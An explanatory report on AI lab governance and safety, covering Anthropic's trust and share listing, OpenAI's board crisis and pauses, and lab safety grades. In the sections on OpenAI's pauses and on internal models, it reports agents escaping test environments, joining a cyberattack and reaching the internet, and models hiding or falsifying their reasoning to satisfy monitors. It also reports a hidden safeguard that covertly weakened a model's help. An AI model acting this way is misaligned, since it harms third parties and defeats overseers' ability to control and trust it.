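In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees who choose some of its directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), lawyers who advised the company on the trust's original design, describe that design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. They can ask Anthropic for information, though the company may withhold some, for example to protect customers' secrets.

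According to Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, a special share gives the trust the power to elect and remove most of the directors, in practice four out of seven. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company.

In late October the trust had four members and an empty seat. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them as a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist. None of them is known mainly for AI safety research, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than a safety body. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the trust also has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trustees can advise, but their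 real power is to choose directors.

The founders control most other votes through Founder LLC, a company they own. It holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, however many shares the public buys. That includes the vote on the other three directors. Lichtenberg explains that if a majority of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow the public's. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

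When the trust began, a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, called the same rule a "kill switch" and considered it a sensible protection for investors, but agreed that it weakened the trust.

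According to NPR, dissolving the trust now takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Outside investors can't dissolve it without the founders, so it is better protected from them than before, but it has less protection from the people who run the company.

### If the trust's directors wanted a delay

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in $5 billion a quarter. The four directors chosen by the trust want two more months of testing, and they outvote the other three, who want to release it now.

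| Who objects | What they could do | Could it stop the delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders | Sell their shares or sue | Not directly |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Use their position as suppliers or customers, since their special shares carry no general vote | Only through pressure |
| Most of the founders | Replace the other three directors | No |
| All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders | Dissolve the trust | Yes, if they act in time |
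| The trustees | Remove directors they chose | Yes |
| Employees | Threaten to leave | Possibly |

One founder who thought the tests were worthwhile could save the trust by refusing to dissolve it. A listed company usually needs weeks to arrange a shareholder vote, so much of the testing delay might be over before the vote. But if directors knew that the founders were united, the threat to dissolve the trust might be enough to make them settle for two weeks of testing instead of two months.

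Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described almost this situation to NPR, with founders and employees joining forces to neutralize the trustees. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the two groups together can overrule the trust.

The delay would also fail if just one of the trust's four directors opposed it, and an empty seat could have the same effect. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the trust had yet to fill one of its four board seats in early October 2026, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. Under those rules, which predate the listing, he would have decided a three-to-three vote.

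Directors also have to know when there is a reason to delay. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Its members depend largely on Anthropic's staff to run the tests and explain the results. The trust gets advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but loops doesn't list ordinary releases among them.

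### The flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, a day after the MisAnthropic Statement called the company "not a safe AI company". Anthropic was soon worth more than $1 trillion. Tallarita told NPR that the share price would react to safety decisions that hurt profits, giving investors a reason to push back. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expected the staff's new wealth to raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

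Amodei replied that the money made Anthropic stronger and that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said. A promise made at a stock market celebration is weak evidence. Anthropic's defenders have a better argument, which is that the company told investors before they bought that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Shareholders who bought knowing this have less reason to complain about such decisions, and they have too few votes to do much about them.

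Investors often accept this kind of arrangement. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This may only be because founders of the most promising companies can demand more control.

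Anthropic's structure is therefore a strong protection against outside shareholders. But employees can put pressure on a board without having votes, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

### OpenAI's board against Sam Altman

OpenAI started as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that could raise money from investors but capped their returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. The non-profit's board kept control of the whole company.

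On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no vote on the decision. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been preparing to let employees sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors left.

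*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, attributes Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive to the influence of Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI couldn't replace. The board had the legal power to choose a chief executive but couldn't run the company without its staff.

Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's directors did more harm than good by their own standards. The company nearly collapsed, Altman became harder to remove, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left. Fried and Reiter compare this to Ben & Jerry's, where independent directors could overrule the owner, Unilever, to protect the company's social mission. In 2021 the Ben & Jerry's directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever responded by giving the partner what it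 needed to keep selling there permanently.

They warn that such directors can do too much as well as too little. But two companies are very few to generalize from, and one of them was an ice cream company rather than an AI lab. It is also hard to know how OpenAI's safety work would have fared if the board had never acted.

The crisis may not have been a direct contest between safety and profit. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review. The review concluded that the board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. Other accounts give safety as part of the reason. Whatever the reason, Anthropic's trust would face the same problem if the staff sided with the founders, and Anthropic's staff now have far more money at stake.

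### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its October 2025 restructuring, because both states regulate the non-profit. They agreed on several conditions:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the business and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
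- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require more safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the board of the business but can attend its meetings. Within a year, at least one other Foundation director also had to be outside that board.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

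On paper, these conditions are stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance different interests. If OpenAI's directors faced the choice in the earlier example, they couldn't legally weigh the $5 billion a quarter against the case for more testing. Public officials can also enforce OpenAI's agreement, whereas only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty.

OpenAI's structure is weaker in other ways. The Foundation received about a quarter of the business, so it has more money for charity when OpenAI grows. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in its growth. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the board of the business, and that Altman selected the current board. Directors who approve a launch for the business may find it hard to object to it at the Foundation.

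Fried told Gioino that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the board was in 2023, though he doubts they will do anything drastic soon. He also wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement because it was making a stock market listing difficult. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans.

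### Labs with a parent company or a controlling owner

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no equivalent of the trust or the Foundation. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that Google had refused. Google's profits pay for DeepMind's research, so the lab doesn't have to raise money from outside investors. But its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary listed company that can overrule it.

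Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Either could delay a model for safety reasons even if most other shareholders objected. They could also release one over the objections of their safety staff, and no independent body inside the company could stop them.

Protection from investors is good for safety only if the people it protects want to be careful. Investors sometimes ask for more safety. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and Meta resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan. Anthropic's founders have a similar power to ignore shareholders, although seven people share it and the trust chooses most of the board.

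### How to tell whether a structure changed a decision

The best evidence that a legal structure protects safety would be a case in which managers wanted to release a model, the directors or a safety committee refused, and the company waited. Board minutes, court testimony or a published veto could reveal one. OpenAI's old structure did allow its nonprofit board to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but the company agreed to reinstate him within five days.

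A lack of vetoes is harder to interpret, because managers may drop a risky plan they know the board would reject, or the board may approve whatever managers propose. It would help to know how often OpenAI's committee has asked for more safeguards, and whether the company added them.

Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models 11 days after its shares began trading, so the listing didn't prevent the pause. The trust may not have made a difference, though. Amodei had been publicly arguing for pacing since September, and Anthropic might have paused with an ordinary board. A stronger test of the trust would be a pause that its directors imposed against his wishes, especially if they kept the pause in place after the share price fell.

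## What have labs given up for the sake of safety?

Labs have delayed products, turned away customers and stopped training models for safety reasons. A company that cared only about profit would presumably have done less of this. Defenders of the labs add that a careful lab can make its rivals more careful, so its sacrifices may protect people from models it didn't build.

In a public exchange in October 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine of Anthropic's actions and asked what kind of company it really was. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Dario Amodei replied two days later with nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer.

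### The race to the top

Amodei's main defense was the "race to the top", in which rivals copy a careful lab's safety practices. Suppose a lab builds a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, and its model still sells well. Other labs can no longer argue that such a filter would ruin them. Governments can require one, and customers and job applicants can ask why other labs lack one.

The argument depends on four premises:

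- A lab has to be at the frontier for others to copy it.
- Others are able to copy its practices.
- Rivals actually do copy them.
- The gain outweighs the danger of adding another strong competitor.

Amodei says the race to the top works far better when the careful company is at the frontier. This is plausible for safeguards, because a filter working on a weak model is little evidence that it will work on a strong one. But a lab doesn't have to be first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like Anthropic's RSP after September 2023, when many people considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the best model available. Amodei's premise therefore supports staying close to the leader, but it doesn't support Anthropic's stronger claim, in a comment Calvin criticized, that "you can't do safety from second place".

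Some safety practices are much easier to copy than others. A rival can write a safety framework in a few months and build a filter from a published description. It can't easily copy Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because its owners would have to give up power. A lab can also copy a practice but leave out the demanding parts. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks let them take rivals' weaker safeguards into account, and Anthropic later dropped its own promise to pause.

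Frameworks have spread, first to other labs and then into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish one. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. Anthropic supported SB 53, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version. But Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticized the New York bill in 2025, saying some of its key definitions were too broad or unclear, so Anthropic can't take all the credit for these laws.

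It is harder to show that Anthropic caused the spread. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators could also explain why labs adopted similar frameworks. The British government, for example, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before a summit it hosted in November 2023. The nonprofit now called METR had also helped develop the idea behind the RSP, though it needed a lab willing to go first.

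A better example of copying comes from September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Within hours, Sam Altman agreed that it was a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same" (Grech 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Altman named Amodei in his post, and no law required the change. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication, so its version may be weaker than Anthropic's, but it would be hard to explain without Anthropic's example.

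In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous critic calls that strategy deeply flawed but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The fourth premise has the least support. In Gan's model, even a third lab that almost stops its capability research leaves the chance of catastrophe slightly higher than if that lab had never existed (57% rather than 53%). Copying would have to make up the difference, and Gan doesn't model copying. On the other hand, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and might have sped it up if they had stayed.

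Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people there know how serious the dangers are but feel they have to win the race (Fortune, 2026). He thinks they justify this by believing that no rival would act as responsibly. But he also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors (Axios, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He worried that the pressure would lead it to do so later. Coxon is a credible witness on both points because he gave up his shares to leave and had little reason to flatter the company.

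### Nine charges and nine sacrifices

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out both lists. Calvin's nine charges fall into three groups:

- Anthropic is speeding up AI development. It has a team designing its own chips, $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on computing for AI research, and it says Claude now leads 26% of its AI development tasks.
- It has weakened its commitments. It dropped its promise to pause, and it wrote a second framework, for legal compliance, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally.
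- It has dealt badly with government. It told Congress that a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, best explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and later retreated from this. It made the "second place" comment. It also circulated a draft bill that would override parts of state AI law and make it hard for the federal government to block a model.

Other reports support Calvin's figures. Anthropic told investors that it expected to spend at least $518 billion on AI infrastructure over a decade, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its maximum of $567 billion from the public filing. Most of Anthropic's computing bill went to research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

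Amodei replied that the chips, computing deals and AI-led research were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. But Calvin is worried about that ordinary business. If Anthropic believes it must be at the frontier to influence its rivals, it will build as fast as a company that simply wants to win, so we can't tell from its spending which kind of company it is.

Amodei defended the changes to Anthropic's commitments as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that the company could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better.

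The criticism of Anthropic's draft bill may be the most damaging, because a law can raise standards even at labs that don't want to follow another lab's example. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a defense by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a dangerous model that lacked adequate safeguards. Cimino said this power needed protection against abuse, though he agreed that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody could use it. He also promised to revise the parts that overrode state law.

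Mowshowitz answers that the government should be able to take a model down before the dispute over it is settled, since some mistakes with advanced AI could be permanent. He suspects Anthropic of putting its business interests first. A discussion draft is weaker evidence than a bill the company fought to pass, but it shows what Anthropic was prepared to offer.

The table lists Amodei's nine decisions, along with ways in which each might also have helped Anthropic.

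| Decision | Main cost | Possible benefit to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Political attacks | Rivals must follow rules it already followed |
| Strict biological safeguards | Computing power and some customers | Lower risk of a ruinous disaster |
| Delaying Mythos-class models | Four months of general sales | Fewer attacks that use its model |
| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Political attacks | Limits on rivals as well |
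| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Federal business and a long court case | Support from staff and some customers |
| Supporting limits on chip exports | A quarrel with a chip supplier | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Lost sales | Harder for competitors to copy its models |
| Publishing long safety reports | Staff time and bad publicity | Trust |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Valuable shares | Reputation |

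Independent reports confirm several of the costs. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to suit itself, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei's later call for government power over releases brought another attack from Sacks, which Kahn (2026) described in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

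Sacks questions Amodei's motive, but his accusation supports Amodei's claim about the cost. The accusation isn't very convincing about SB 53, because that law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they don't protect Anthropic from small startups.

Anthropic's support for limits on chip exports is a less clear case. Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic uses, told Fortune (2025) that lobbying for regulatory capture was "not a 'race to the top'". Nvidia has its own reasons to oppose the limits, since it sells chips. But the limits hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so a company with no interest in safety might support them too.

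Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies has a more direct cost. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in September 2025 that the policy would reduce revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

### When a cost is evidence of sincerity

A sacrifice is good evidence that a lab cares about safety only if a lab that didn't care would probably have acted differently.

Suppose a lab is equally likely to be sincere or to care only about profit, and that a sincere lab would delay a risky model 80% of the time and a profit-seeking one 20% of the time. If the lab delays, the probability that it is sincere rises to 80%.

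Now suppose an early release would probably lead to expensive lawsuits, so a profit-seeking lab would delay 70% of the time. The same delay should then raise your confidence only from 50% to about 53%, because the lab had a selfish reason to accept the same lost sales.

A filter blocks the same requests whatever the lab's motive for building it. The motive matters mainly for predicting what the lab will do when safety becomes more expensive or nobody is watching.

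A safety measure may even give a lab an advantage. In June 2026 Anthropic apologized for a hidden safeguard in its Claude Fable 5 model. The safeguard detected requests about developing frontier language models and made the model's help less effective without telling the user. Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026) welcomed this but wanted the company to drop the restriction entirely. Slowing dangerous research could improve safety, but many of the people it slowed would have been Anthropic's competitors.

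### Four months without Mythos

Amodei said Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026. On April 7 the company revealed that Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use the models. Anthropic released them more widely once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks.

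Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders can't easily check this, but they can roughly estimate the lost revenue. Anthropic's revenue averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If an earlier general release of Mythos had added 10% to that, which is only a guess, four months of delay cost about $1.1 billion in revenue. The net loss would have been smaller if serving Mythos had taken chips away from other paying customers.

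The delay also benefited Anthropic. If criminals had used Mythos to shut down hospitals, the company could have faced lawsuits and a government ban. Axios reports that the April announcement pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry, so Anthropic may not have been completely free to choose the release date. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Amodei's whole list. He thinks the costs were substantial, but that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did, including in ways the public couldn't see.

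The delay is still decent evidence of sincerity. Anthropic could have released the model with weaker safeguards and argued that defenders needed it too, or said less about what the model could do. Under the race models, a lab with a lead of several months would also be strongly tempted to use it to win customers.

The delay probably helped the public as well, because defenders had time to repair flaws before everyone else could use Mythos to find them. Constantin notes, however, that by October Anthropic itself said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Four months is half the time between February and October, but a longer delay at one lab would have achieved less and less as others caught up.

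### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's refusal to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose may be its most convincing sacrifice. The Pentagon had awarded it a contract in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, only about 1% of what the company earned in the first half of 2026, so losing the contract alone wouldn't have hurt much. But the president's order to federal agencies and the Department of War's "supply-chain risk" designation could cost Anthropic far more.

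In August 2026 a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, Nolan reports. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation however the litigation ended. It said customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts.

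Anthropic went to court against the Pentagon, one of the most powerful customers in the world, rather than accept its terms. A profit-seeking company would probably have accepted them, or at least compromised once the president became involved. It could have told critics that the law already limited what the military could do.

The refusal may have helped Anthropic in some ways. Many AI researchers don't want to build autonomous weapons, and some customers may trust a company more if it stands up to a government. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly throughout the dispute, but it might have grown faster without the designation, and few companies would enter a dispute with the president as a way to recruit staff.

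We should also be careful about what we infer from Anthropic's refusal, which covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons but not military work in general. A company can refuse two uses of its models and still develop them too fast. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. If he is right, employees who are proud of the refusal might be more willing to excuse a rushed release.

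The dispute gives little support to the idea of a race to the top. By July, Anthropic was becoming isolated in nearly every major policy fight, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic's stand may have been right, but it could raise industry standards only if other labs took the same position.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a closed testing environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training. On August 18 it said it was slowing AI development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

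The pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller ones continued. Tests had also indicated that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework.

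A company that cared only about profit might well have paused too. OpenAI's models had just attacked another business, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits, new laws and angry customers. OpenAI also had to repair its testing systems before it could trust them. Altman said the breach forced the company to pause.

OpenAI's second pause is better evidence. On September 20, an agent that wasn't supposed to have internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI reported this within a week and again stopped training its most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). An OpenAI researcher said the company had also stopped running its most capable models until it could strengthen its systems. This incident did far less damage than the first, so OpenAI could more easily have fixed the gap quietly and carried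 on.

But OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny, and it would have looked much worse if someone else had revealed the escape. Kahn adds that the research firm Transluce had found evidence of another possible hacking attempt by an OpenAI agent on the same weekend. OpenAI may therefore not have disclosed everything.

The company also made changes that could outlast the pauses. In an interview summarized in *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said it had moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources from training toward safety. If he meant 5% to 10% of all its computing, the shift alone could exceed the 6% of research computing that Anthropic used for safety in one week of July. But Chen didn't give a total, and the companies may define safety work differently. If permanent, the shift would be a larger sacrifice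 than pausing one kind of training for two weeks.

OpenAI paused twice in three months while its rivals continued, which contradicts the simplest version of the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. The pauses delayed some of its work, but it had released Astra by October, and its revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter.

### Google's missed chance with chatbots

Google DeepMind has no equally well-documented pause in recent years, but one of the best examples comes from Google Brain, the research group that merged with DeepMind in 2023. Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but didn't release it to the public, partly because executives thought it fell short of the company's safety and fairness standards, The Wall Street Journal reported. Two of its creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left to start their own company.

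OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google spent years trying to catch up. In 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license technology from Shazeer's company and rehire him.

Google had reasons besides safety to delay releasing a chatbot. One that invented facts could have damaged trust in its search engine, and one that worked well could have taken clicks away from its search ads. The delay is also a bad example of a race to the top, since OpenAI didn't copy it and Google hurried out its own chatbot, Bard, a few months after ChatGPT.

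We may also underestimate what Google DeepMind gives up for safety. Google sells many other products, so it could afford to delay a model and would not have to explain the delay to new investors. An unannounced decision not to build something would leave little public evidence.

### Models that labs keep for themselves

By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). These sources said the models were difficult or even impossible to control in some tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

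Some employees thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option was to keep future frontier models inside the labs and use them to develop products for customers. Employees who knew about the models told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even when that was costly.

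Anthropic is right about internal models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI models that the public couldn't use. An internal model may also have access to a lab's code, its security systems and the training of its successor. Withholding a model from the public prevents outsiders from misusing it, but does much less to stop the model from escaping or sabotaging the lab's own work.

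A lab also gives up less than it appears to when it withholds a model. Suppose a model could earn $3 billion in a quarter, but using it internally would bring the next model forward by two months. The lab would lose the sales but improve its position against rivals. With fewer customers to serve, it might also have more chips for research. Investors would eventually want the revenue, but for a while a lab could develop models faster while appearing to show restraint.

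Delaying training is a clearer sacrifice than delaying a release, because the lab can neither sell the model nor use it in its own research. Anthropic told Mills it had delayed pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, for one recent model to allow for more security, but didn't say for how long. The general pause that Anthropic announced six days after Mills's report covered releases but not training.

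## How are labs graded on safety, and what do the grades measure?

Several organizations publish safety grades so that customers, journalists and job applicants can compare labs quickly, without weighing every promise a lab has withdrawn against every product it has delayed. The best known are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI.

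### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders check the results.
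- Current harms (9) covers scores on safety benchmarks, users' privacy, past incidents and military work.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers how well a company's published policy identifies and limits dangers.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
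- Information sharing (10) covers what a company publishes, which voluntary agreements it has joined and how it responds to proposed laws.

Most of the evidence came from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026.

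Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who has worked on mathematical models of AI races. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

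| | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
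| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The numbers follow the American school system, in which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F nothing. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Anthropic's six letters therefore give

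(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55,

which is slightly below its published score of 2.66. The likely reason is that the institute rounds letters down. Anthropic's 2.66 appears as a C+ even though it is only 0.04 short of a B-, and the domain letters probably hide similar fractions.

Small changes in letter grades can be misleading. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the December 2025 edition to a C, but its score is 0.02 below the boundary, and one passage of the report still lists it as a C+. The difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is also too small to be meaningful. The 0.69 gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is much more likely to be meaningful.

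### What the reviewers found

The top three companies do more testing than the others and publish more about it, but the reviewers found that none of the three had an explicit strategy for keeping control of AI smarter than people. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people cause serious harm. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its own use of a model, and it admitted that the testing finished after staff had been using the model widely.

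Labs received the harshest grades for different reasons. xAI failed on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others, including children. Mistral and DeepSeek had no safety framework to grade. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticizing it.

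The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic nevertheless got the best grade for its framework, a B-. The reviewers graded each policy as it stood in June 2026, and Anthropic's still had the most detailed thresholds and more outside review than the others. The grade doesn't reflect how much the policy had changed, which matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether a lab will keep its word.

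Mistral replied that the index penalizes companies that let anyone download their models. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it said that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe. Its point about control is reasonable, since a hospital and a games studio need different safeguards, but customers can also remove safeguards. Releasing models openly also doesn't prevent Mistral from testing them for dangerous abilities or publishing a safety framework.

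The Chinese companies may be harder to compare with the others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) warned that it scores companies on self-governance and disclosure, which are much less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates AI more heavily. In the 2026 edition, the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain, but the Chinese companies' grades remained low.

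### Other scorecards

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades how companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The weights make the method easier to repeat than one that lets each reviewer decide what matters.

In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and OpenAI also lead the 2026 index, but that index puts Meta far behind Google DeepMind. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, explained that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments. The index also counts research and testing, so a lab that does careful work without promising to continue it will do better there.

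The agreement about first place is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate studies would be, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence. The institute's own reviewers did choose the grades.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their models, including their training data, computing use and effects after release. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added new criteria and assessed xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, which may explain part of the fall.

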